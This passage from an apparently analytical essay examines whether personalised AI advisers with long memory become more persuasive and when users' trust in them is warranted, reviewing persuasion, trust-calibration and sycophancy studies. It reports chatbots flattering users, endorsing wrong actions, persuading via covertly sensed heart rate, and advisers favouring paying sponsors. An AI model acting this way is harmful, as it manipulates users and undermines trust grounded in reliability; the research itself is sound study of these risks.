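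Some newer studies do not directly compare tailored AI messages with untailored ones. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 people texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts, tailored to each reader's profile, moved opinions no more than neutral texts did. So a profile is not enough to make a text persuasive, but without untailored GPT-4 texts for comparison, the study cannot show whether the profile helped. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that AI advertisements tailored to personality were about as popular as human ones, while AI advertisements that used general appeals, such as to authority or scarcity, beat human ones by 59.1% to 40.9%. These results come from separate studies with different advertisements, each comparing AI with human work, so they do not show whether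 general appeals work better than tailoring.

### Richer information about the person

One objection to many of these experiments is that age, sex and party reveal little about what would persuade a particular person. Teeny and Matz raised it against Hackenburg and Margetts, arguing that tailoring should work only when it uses traits that matter to the person, such as personality or moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) largely agreed. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation.

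A very full profile can make an AI much more persuasive, at least in simulation. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models try to persuade simulated clients in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests. Another language model played each client from a written profile that covered personality and manner of speaking. Giving the persuader that profile raised its average persuasion score by about 18%. But because the client was played from the same profile, the persuader knew everything there was to know about it, far more than any file on a real person could provide. An AI judge awarded the scores, and the check against real people involved only five of them. Unlike with Caffier's donors, giving the persuader a wrong profile made little difference.

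With real people, even information about their own interests can hinder persuasion. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK to decide the budget of a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the sum was too high, using the same counterarguments for everyone. One version of the assistant explained them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Another added praise and emojis, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

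The plain version of the assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring it to people's hobbies, without added warmth, reduced this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale. Warmth alone reduced it by about the same amount. The version with both had nearly the same effect as the plain one. All versions strongly influenced what people decided. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between versions.

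Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the argument. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and none of the extra words were about the flood barrier. Tailoring may also have made it more obvious that the assistant was trying to persuade. The experiment tested a limited kind of personalisation, because the assistant could change only how it presented its arguments. A friend who knows the nurse well would choose different arguments for her, as well as different analogies. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI system built its explanations around each person's criteria for a decision. People agreed with its advice more often in two of three tasks.

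### Live signals from the body

Some personal information, such as heart rate, changes during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

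In the first half, while the sensing was still secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not, a large difference for such a scale. Over all four conversations, sensing was also associated with an additional shift in opinion of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. Participants moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without it.

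The study had only 24 participants, recruited through a university, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the difference in ratings runs from 0.66 to 2.17 points, and small studies that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it. The conversations after the disclosure also always came last, because participants could not unlearn that the chatbot was reading their pulse. The advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points in those conversations, but tiredness or practice, rather than the disclosure, might explain that. The result from the first half does not have this problem, because some participants began with sensing on and others with it off. These two groups were not quite equal in size, and correcting for that gives a difference of 1.34 points.

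The cause of the effect is less clear. The chatbot with sensing had both the measurements and the instructions to adapt, and the one without had neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both, in 38 when it had only the instructions and in 7 when it had only the data. So the measurements changed the replies, but Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. It may simply have become more assertive, which could persuade people without any insight into them. Giving another group's chatbot the same instructions but fake measurements would help to settle this.

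### What months of memory might add

So far, the experiments support only a weak form of premise 1. Personal information made AI systems slightly more persuasive in political conversations and had mixed effects elsewhere. But none of these systems had close to eight months of conversations to draw on. Even the Google DeepMind trial that gave a chatbot summaries of earlier conversations lasted only five days.

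There is good reason to expect personalisation to have a larger effect in personal advice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it can work only to the extent that people respond differently to the same message, and that their small result suggests they mostly don't. That is plausible for national policy, where a striking fact about a tax may move most readers in the same direction. But when the decision is whether to resign, a point about pension rights might persuade a nurse with twenty years of service to stay and have no effect on one who started recently.

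In that case, though, the argument persuades her because it is a good argument for her. Counting only changes of mind does not show whether the file led to better advice or just made the adviser more persuasive. To find out, researchers would also need to test whether the file makes the adviser more persuasive when it argues for the worse option.

Memory might also save time. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even a model without personal data could learn about the participant as they talked. Models told to draw out the person's views before arguing were about 1.5 points less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the person's own moral values were about 0.8 points less persuasive. These results count against the idea that an AI persuades people by understanding them. But in a nine-minute conversation, drawing out someone's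 views leaves less time for arguing. An adviser with a long memory would already have much of this information and could spend more of the conversation arguing.

These experiments did not test several of the more worrying claims about long-term profiles. One is that an adviser could learn what works on a particular person by trying different approaches over months and keeping those that succeed. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, but it learned what worked on people in general and on people with similar data. Another claim is that an adviser could wait for the right moment, such as the end of a bad shift. Wei's chatbot adjusted to people's state from one reply to the next, but it could not choose when to raise a subject. The experiments also did not test Dorri and Zwick's suggestion that a system could gain influence by choosing which episodes from someone's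 past to bring up.

It is also unclear whether small effects add up. When people had a single conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect on their political opinions remained a month later. If later conversations on the same subject each added a little, an adviser that the nurse talks to every evening could shift her views much further than any of these experiments suggest. But the effect might level off after a few conversations, once she had heard the best arguments, or she might learn to recognise and discount the adviser's habits.

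A longer experiment could test much of this using the donation study's three-way comparison. People who had used an adviser for months would ask it about a real decision, and it would answer using their own history, no history, or someone else's history. If answers using their own history persuaded them more than answers using none, long-term memory would have made the adviser more persuasive. The answers using someone else's history would show whether the details have to be right, or whether the adviser only has to talk as if it had known them for a long time.

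## When trust in an AI adviser is warranted

A chatbot does not necessarily wrong the nurse by changing her mind about resigning. She may be right to let it if she trusts it for good reasons. Premise 3 of the worry is that trust can grow from things other than reliability and loyalty. To test this premise, we need an account of which reasons for trust are good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered a decade of research and found no single definition of appropriate trust. Two accounts are precise enough to apply to the nurse, but they differ on whether her trust in the provider must also be assessed.

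### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from a simple definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. For AI, they narrow this to trust that a system will do something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract may be explicit or assumed, and it depends on context, since a system may do well on familiar cases and badly on unusual ones.

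The nurse probably assumes several contracts. She expects the chatbot to correctly calculate how long her savings would last, keep her secrets, and recommend whatever is best for her. The last expectation is unwritten, and the provider may never have agreed to it. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their systems keep, so that users do not assume others.

They call a model trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A user trusts the model to keep the contract if she thinks it can and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change her trust. Trust also requires risk, meaning she must think that a bad outcome is possible and would matter to her. If the nurse had already resigned and asked only out of curiosity,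 she would not be trusting the chatbot's answer.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a trustworthy system can earn warranted trust. A user may see that its reasoning matches her idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respected studies. Or she may learn that it has performed well, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Seeing the reasoning warrants trust only if the reasons shown actually produced the answer, and someone with no idea of what good reasoning about pensions looks like gains nothing from a clear explanation. A record of good performance warrants trust only if the test cases resemble the ones the user will bring. For example, good results on medical exam questions would be little evidence that a system gives good career advice.

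The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure a person's trust, make the system worse or better, and measure the trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust is warranted. Suppose the nurse's trust falls from 80 to 70 out of 100 when the provider substitutes a much weaker model with the same manner and the same file on her. Most of her trust did not depend on how good the advice was. This measurement is more informative than the yes-or-no definition, which almost all trust would meet, because almost anyone would stop trusting an adviser that began to talk gibberish.

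Trust can also have the right cause and still be too strong. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, give the example of a doctor who stops checking a medical system's results because a new feature shows summary statistics about the system's training data. The feature is a real property of the system, but it is no reason to stop checking. They therefore want trust to be justified as well as warranted, meaning that the user has good grounds for believing the system is trustworthy and reduces her checking only as far as those grounds allow.

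### The adviser and its provider

Jacovi and colleagues exclude from their definition trust in the developer, which they regard as ordinary trust between people. They hold that a developer's intentions are reflected in what the model can and cannot do. That is reasonable for a fixed model, but the nurse also depends on what the provider does next month, which nobody can determine by testing today's model.

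In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that users place trust in both the assistant and its developer. For that trust to be warranted, each must be competent and aligned. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must serve the user's values and interests. The developer must have the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to keep it serving those values and interests. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so they are writing about the kind of product their employer sells.

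An assistant may be misaligned even though its developer means well. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that gives convincing but unsafe advice because it was trained on forum posts by laypeople. The developer may also be at fault. For example, a user may think that her assistant books holidays as a trusted friend would, when its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her.

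Calling trust "justified" can mean that the trusted party really is trustworthy, or that the trust is reasonable given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls the first kind well-grounded and the second justified. A user who trusts a good adviser on a lucky guess has well-grounded trust that isn't justified. If a provider deceives a user with forged test results, the user's trust may be justified but not well-grounded. Manzini and colleagues care most about whether the trusted party deserves trust, but they ask what evidence users should have, because users have nothing else to go by.

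Some of the evidence that trust is warranted has to come from the design of the assistant. Developers should test how people respond to the assistant as well as what it can do, to find features that lead people to misjudge it. Friendliness need not mislead people. For example, a friendly AI tutor may get a child to practise calculus without giving the child false beliefs about the tutor's competence. But a well-designed assistant can still behave unexpectedly once millions of people use it, and its developer holds a great deal of sensitive information about them. So Manzini and colleagues also ask for evidence about the company, such as claims precise enough for outsiders to disprove, testers who work independently of the people building the product, and monitoring after release. Because companies have commercial aims and legitimate reasons to keep some safety information secret, the third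 kind of evidence comes from regulators, auditors and professional bodies that can check the company's claims and give users a way to seek redress.

Such evidence partly replaces trust. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's motives can still rely on licensing, professional rules and the law. Some philosophers call this assured reliance, and Manzini and colleagues suggest that it suits cases where the other party may have legitimate interests that conflict with one's own. Assured reliance describes a user's relationship with a commercial provider better than friendship does. But most of the documents are written for experts, so the nurse still has to trust whoever reads them for her.

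### The case against trusting machines

Both accounts assume that a person can trust an AI system. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on such systems but cannot trust them, because trust involves a belief about the other party's motives. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again without trusting her to, whereas a man with a chronic illness trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years.

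Philosophers disagree about which motives matter for trust. Russell Hardin argues that I trust you when I believe your interests "encapsulate" mine, meaning that you take my interests into account because they are mine, typically because you want our relationship to continue. He added that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them, although he might rely on it heavily. The ideal personalised adviser comes close to this description. Annette Baier and Karen Jones instead treat goodwill as central to trust. Hatherley argues that AI systems cannot be trusted in the sense meant by any of these theories, because they have no motives.

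Trust also creates obligations. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust ought to try to help, and deserves blame for not trying. If an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital rather than the system. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case from sociology. Trust between people is mutual, gives each party claims on the other, and leaves open the possibility of betrayal. Betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray her. It would also be odd for her to demand that the robot treat her as she deserves. A sociologist could conclude that researchers who study trust in robots are applying the concept to the wrong kind of thing.

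The sceptics' theories have difficulty explaining even trust between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) argues that if no single definition fits all trust between people, anyone who uses a particular definition to rule out trust in machines has to defend that choice.

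A more direct reply is that people who trust a machine are trusting those who made or tested it. Companies have interests, can make commitments and deserve blame for breaking them, so this derived trust escapes most of the sceptics' objections. But it cannot fully explain trust in machines. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, points out that a climber with an old rope wants to know whether this rope will hold after years of wear, and the manufacturer's good intentions cannot guarantee that. Makers of machine-learning systems also do not fully understand how their products work.

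Nguyen proposes that one kind of trust does not require the trusted thing to have a mind. To trust something in this sense is to be disposed to rely on it without questioning it. Someone crossing firm ground trusts it, because she walks without thinking about whether it will hold. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she still has to rely on the ground, but she tests it at every step. Nguyen thinks this kind of trust often occurs together with trust in people's goodwill, and does not offer it as a replacement. This account also explains why people feel betrayed when an object fails after becoming part of how they function, much like their own memory or hands.

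Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude fits a user who, after eight months of nightly conversations, acts on an answer without wondering whether it is sound. Nguyen regards this attitude as a reasonable way for limited beings to cope, since nobody can question everything. The theory shows that such trust is possible, but not that a given adviser deserves it. A user who has stopped questioning an adviser will also be slow to notice if its advice gets worse.

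Ferrario avoids the dispute by starting from reliance, since everyone agrees that people can rely on machines. Suppose two lung specialists use the same AI system equally well, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. One reads the technical documentation and questions colleagues before every decision, while the other does not need to. Ferrario would say that the second trusts the system more. On this view, trust is a measure of how efficient a person's reliance is, and it rises as the person puts less effort into checking and expects to gain more. Reliance is calibrated when it results from a correct assessment of what the system can do. This definition keeps Jacovi and colleagues' idea about causes but applies it to behaviour, which is easier to observe than an attitude.

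A drawback of Ferrario's framework is that it treats all reliance as involving some trust, so the nurse counts as trusting the chatbot to some degree even if she follows its advice with grave doubts. For personal advice, it is more useful to distinguish trust as an attitude from reliance as a behaviour. Ferrario also concedes that nobody has yet tested the framework systematically, and that users can rarely tell at the time whether an answer is correct.

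Whether the nurse should follow a particular piece of advice depends on how good the advice is likely to be, and the category-error debate has little bearing on that. The debate matters more for what she may expect, and from whom. Hatherley and the defenders of derived trust agree that responsibility lies with people and institutions. If she feels that the chatbot owes her loyalty, the provider is the party that could actually owe it.

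### A warm adviser, a paid adviser and a new model

Suppose the nurse's chatbot gives excellent advice, but she trusts it only because it is kind to her. Jacovi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models often go together because well-funded projects tend to have both. But if the model got worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the model just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model performs well. Warmth is an even poorer guide than polish, because a provider can change a chatbot's tone with a line of instructions.

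In the *Encyclopedia*'s terms, the nurse's trust is well-grounded but not justified. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and perhaps nothing will, and she needn't stop taking the advice. But she lacks a reason for trusting it that would disappear if the advice became bad, such as one based on a comparison with what a careers adviser told her. The chatbot's warmth would be a good reason to trust it under a different contract. If all she wants at midnight is kind company, she should judge the chatbot by its kindness.

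Even strong evidence that an adviser is competent may not protect a user when the adviser's provider earns money from its recommendations. In the course example, the adviser on commission could tell without error whether the course suited the person asking, yet a lenient user gained nothing on average from its advice. Jacovi and colleagues can account for this by separating the contracts. The nurse's trust in the adviser's arithmetic may be warranted, but her trust that it recommends only suitable courses cannot be, because the adviser doesn't keep that contract.

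The accounts differ when the provider earns commission but has so far kept it from influencing the advice. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Manzini and colleagues would also ask about the provider's motives and commitments. Their approach is better for someone making plans, since a provider that has avoided favouring sponsors only because it wasn't profitable may start favouring them later.

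Hardin's theory offers only limited reassurance about a provider that lives on subscriptions. The provider wants the nurse to stay, so it has an interest in serving her interests, but the *Encyclopedia* gives a counterexample. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about them. He looks after the interests whose neglect they would notice but ignores their interest in not being objectified, because they don't know about the daydreams. Similarly, the provider has a strong reason to get the tone and the sums right, because the nurse would notice mistakes. It has a weaker reason to care whether a retraining course was worth its price, which she may not learn for years.

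Suppose the provider replaces the model overnight without telling the user. Jacovi and colleagues' experiment makes the same kind of change. If the new model is much worse and her trust doesn't change, at least some of that trust was unwarranted. If the new model is better, she benefits by luck, because her trust still rests on the old model's record. Jacovi and colleagues treat each interaction as if the user had no history with the model, and leave the history of a person's trust to later work. They do, however, quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who says of his word processor that after each upgrade "the trusting of many of the functions becomes tentative and skeptical".

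Hoffman's reaction is right, but it requires noticing the upgrade. Unlike the climber, who can see that her old rope is the same rope, the nurse may have no sign that her adviser is new. In Ferrario's terms, she should start checking it again and trust it less until she has done so.

When an AI adviser's model is replaced, a user's evidence about the provider can remain more useful than her evidence about the old model. If the company tests every new version on cases like hers, and outsiders confirm that it does, she has some reason to rely on the new model from the first day. Manzini and colleagues add that an update can give an assistant abilities users do not expect, such as using more of their data to influence them or making payments on their behalf. She may then misjudge what the adviser can do to her as well as how good its advice is.

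### What an adviser's knowledge of its user is evidence of

The chatbot recalls the nurse's savings, her sister's name and the quarrel in March. An observation supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. The nurse should therefore count these memories as evidence that the chatbot is a good adviser only if a good adviser would be more likely than a bad one to have them.

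An adviser's knowledge of a user warrants her trust that its advice will be relevant, because it can fit advice to her life only if it has the facts about it. If deleting the adviser's file on her made the advice fit worse, and she trusted it less as a result, that part of her trust would be warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. She should trust the adviser only to fulfil the matching contract, which is to take her circumstances into account.

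An adviser's knowledge of its user is not evidence of its loyalty, as the course example shows. Suppose a lenient user thinks her adviser is equally likely to be honest or on commission. The adviser knows her type and, if it is on commission, follows the policy described earlier. Both kinds of adviser read the same file, so if each mentions her savings 90% of the time, hearing about them leaves the probability that the adviser is honest at 50%. Its advice on the course is better evidence. An honest adviser advises against the course 70% of the time and an adviser on commission 40% of the time, so advice against buying raises the probability of honesty to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%. A recommendation to buy lowers it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 33%. Advice that goes against the provider's interests is therefore evidence of loyalty, although a provider might give up some small sales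 to win trust for a large one.

The way an adviser uses facts about a user gives some evidence of its competence. Repeating a fact that the software has placed in front of it shows little, because both strong and weak models can do that. Using the fact sensibly shows more, as when an adviser notices that a user's four months of savings would run out before a six-month course ended. Mistakes are more revealing than successes. An adviser that tells her she has a year of savings has failed at something easy, and she should doubt it on harder questions.

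People naturally take being known as a sign of goodwill, because remembering the details of someone's life takes attention, which people mostly give to those they care about. A friend who asks after the nurse's sister by name therefore gives her some evidence of it, but software can easily retrieve the name whatever its provider wants from her. Manzini and colleagues expect assistants that store personal information and talk with users over long periods to make people feel that they are dealing with a trusted friend, and warn that the feeling may be misplaced. Experiments can test how far users' trust follows an adviser's accuracy rather than cues like these.

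## Whether users' trust follows the adviser's reliability

To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues proposed making an adviser better or worse and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, but they mainly measured whether people followed the advice, not how much they said they trusted it.

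In each of the four experiments, participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, choosing between two options and rating their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was a language model (or, for some people in the last experiment, another participant) instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the share of people who switched to its answer measures how much participants relied on it by then. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

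The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question, according to its record on the first four.

| Experiment | Participant's confidence in own answer | Correct answers revealed | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | High | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
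| 3 | High | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | High | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people learned the correct answers, they relied much more on advisers that had been right. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser even did ten points better than the always-right one, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

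In the third experiment, the 67% of people who followed the adviser with a perfect record gave up a correct belief. The fifth question was one they had already answered correctly, with about 95% confidence, so even this adviser was now arguing for a wrong answer. Their trust was warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it followed the adviser's record, but it still misled them. The feedback that protected people from a bad adviser also made them vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistake, which is an acceptable tradeoff if such mistakes are rare.

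### High trust from the start

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and "is lost rather than gained". They had expected people to begin warily and defer to the adviser once it had proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of the disagreements in people's first conversation, before it had any record. In the first experiment, the share of disagreements won by the always-wrong adviser fell from 56% to 35% over four conversations as people learned of its errors. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

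This conclusion is probably a little too strong, because an adviser that starts at 83% has little room to improve. In the third experiment, where people were harder to persuade, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of those who had seen the record confirmed and 38% of those who had not. So confirmed successes can raise reliance too, at least among people who are sure of their own view. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) did find a clear asymmetry in a different setting. Its 157 participants planned a course schedule with a human adviser, whom an AI sometimes assisted. Mistakes lowered trust in the human, even though every schedule ended up correct, but seeing the AI catch them did not raise trust in the AI.

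AI advisers were also more persuasive than human ones. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to argue for an answer they had rejected. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The experiment therefore compares a knowledgeable AI with laypeople, and does not show how the nurse would weigh a chatbot's advice against a careers adviser's.

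People without feedback could still detect some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% sure of their answer, but about one point among people who were 50% sure. The advantage disappeared when the adviser stated an answer without discussing it, so defending a false claim in conversation seems to help expose it.

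But people who had resisted the adviser's false claims were no more wary of it on the next question. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If the nurse notices that her chatbot got her pension rules wrong, she may well ignore that answer but still accept its next one without question.

### Advice with no answer sheet

Feedback on personal advice is rarely this clear. Jones and colleagues point out that it arrives late for financial, dietary and career advice, that outcomes such as job applications depend on many things besides the advice, and that interpersonal questions may never get a definite answer. If the nurse resigns, she won't find out what would have happened had she stayed.

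The feedback in the experiments was also about as informative as feedback can be, because one adviser was always right and another always wrong. Luck plays a large part in how career advice turns out, so suppose a sound adviser's advice turns out well 65% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%. If the nurse initially thinks she is equally likely to have either, four good outcomes in a row would raise her confidence that she has the sound one to only about 74%. Four career decisions might take her ten years, and the provider would have replaced the model many times by then.

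For advice of this kind, the nurse is therefore in much the same position as the participants who never saw the answers. The exact percentages may not apply to her. The participants earned nothing for being right, probably had no strong feelings about the physics of a billiard ball, and met their adviser in a single session. The nurse has far more at stake and knows more about her own job than any adviser. But people probably ask for advice mostly when they are unsure, and unsure participants were the easiest to persuade, whatever the advice.

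Participants who received no feedback were also arguably not foolish to defer to the adviser if chatbots had usually served them well, since it argued like a chatbot and nobody had shown them that it was wrong. But then their trust came from chatbots' general reputation and the quality of the arguments, and it did not fall when they got a much worse adviser. This strongly supports premise 3, that trust can grow from things other than reliability and loyalty.

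Research suggests that users' trust can depend on things other than an adviser's reliability. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work in which people responded more to the consistency of a model's answers than to their correctness. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can raise trust in an answer even when they give it little support.

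### Agreement and flattery

Agreement may be a worse cue to reliability than consistency or citations, because an adviser can agree with anyone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

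Participants who received endorsement rated the AI 6 to 8% higher for competence and 6 to 9% higher for integrity. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. In the conversations about real conflicts, the endorsing chatbot made people feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Some described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

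If the forum's verdicts were sound, participants in the imagined disputes trusted the adviser more when its advice was worse, which goes beyond failing to track reliability. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from endorsement raising trust and how much from criticism lowering it. Either way, people trusted an adviser less when it told them they were wrong than when it endorsed them.

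The tone of the replies mattered much less than their content. Rewriting them in a warm, human-like style had no significant overall effect on trust or on people's judgement of the dispute. So a user who asks her chatbot to be less friendly may still get advice that takes her side, and may still trust it.

Scepticism about AI offered little protection against flattery either. In one experiment, participants read identical replies that they believed came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, yet its flattery influenced their judgement just as much. Stanford's own account of the research (2026) quotes the project's senior researcher, the linguist Dan Jurafsky, as saying that users know models flatter them. If he is right, knowing this does not stop the flattery from influencing them.

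Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in their transcripts. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, its odds of winning the disagreement were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people more often when they were already wavering.

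### Trusted more, followed no further

To test whether chatbots flatter people more than other people do, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advice, largely from Reddit, and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit's users are unusually argumentative, though Cheng and colleagues also checked some of their results against the judgements of paid online workers. Maier and colleagues ran a closer comparison in which people discussed a real decision with either an AI or another participant.

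Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told everyone who had an adviser whether it was an AI or a person. The AI affirmed what people were doing or planning in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.35, a large difference for such a study (0.92 standard deviations). One of the statements behind this score was that the adviser was loyal and had motives in the participant's best interest, which participants could have learned little about in a four- or five-minute conversation.

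Agreement explains only part of these high ratings. People who found the AI more agreeable trusted it more, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The AI also wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for human advisers, and it shared facts and gave reasons much more often. Facts and reasons are better grounds for trust than agreement, provided that the facts are right and the reasons sound. The differences in what the advisers wrote may also explain why these participants trusted the AI more, while Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a supposed human more. Cheng and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only the label.

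The extra trust had no detectable effect on how much people donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the results are also compatible with the AI having reduced donations by about £10 compared with no advice.

Maier and colleagues suggest that donations were similar because the advice was similar. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and human advisers suggested £35.90. But when the researchers gave the model the same decision directly, it donated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it had moved towards what its users already had in mind. Trust makes little difference to a decision if the adviser recommends roughly what the person was going to do anyway. Similarly, if the nurse had already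 half decided to resign, the chatbot's agreement would not change her plan, though it might stop her from reconsidering it.

So the result does not show that people ignore advisers they trust. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 75% of participants who had talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the figure at 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may already have intended to do what the AI advised.

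### The gap between attitude and behaviour

People's stated trust in an adviser only roughly predicts whether they will follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between stated trust in an AI system and agreement with its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Of the kinds of trust that Yazan and colleagues measured in their flood-barrier experiment, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people followed it.

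How much people rely on an adviser sometimes bears almost no relation to how reliable they think it is. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily because it had social advantages over asking a human expert. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% then adopted its answer to the last question. (Given how unsure they were, about 40% might have switched by chance.) In the second experiment, even without feedback, participants estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the others, but they didn't rely on it more.

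People's judgement is therefore sometimes better than their behaviour. If the nurse stopped to ask herself how often the chatbot had been wrong, she might remember more errors than her habits suggest. People may also respond to the quality of an argument. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and co-authors (2026), in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when its justification was poor. This helps protect people from advisers that argue badly, but a strong model can usually produce a good argument for either side.

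People were much worse at judging an adviser's motives. After the first experiment, participants who had talked to the always-wrong adviser rated it about as likely that the adviser had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7 on average) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9), although it had in fact been following instructions. Participants learned from feedback that the advice was bad, but not why. A user who catches an adviser on commission recommending an unsuitable course could easily assume it was a mistake and keep trusting the adviser's motives.

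### Repairing calibration

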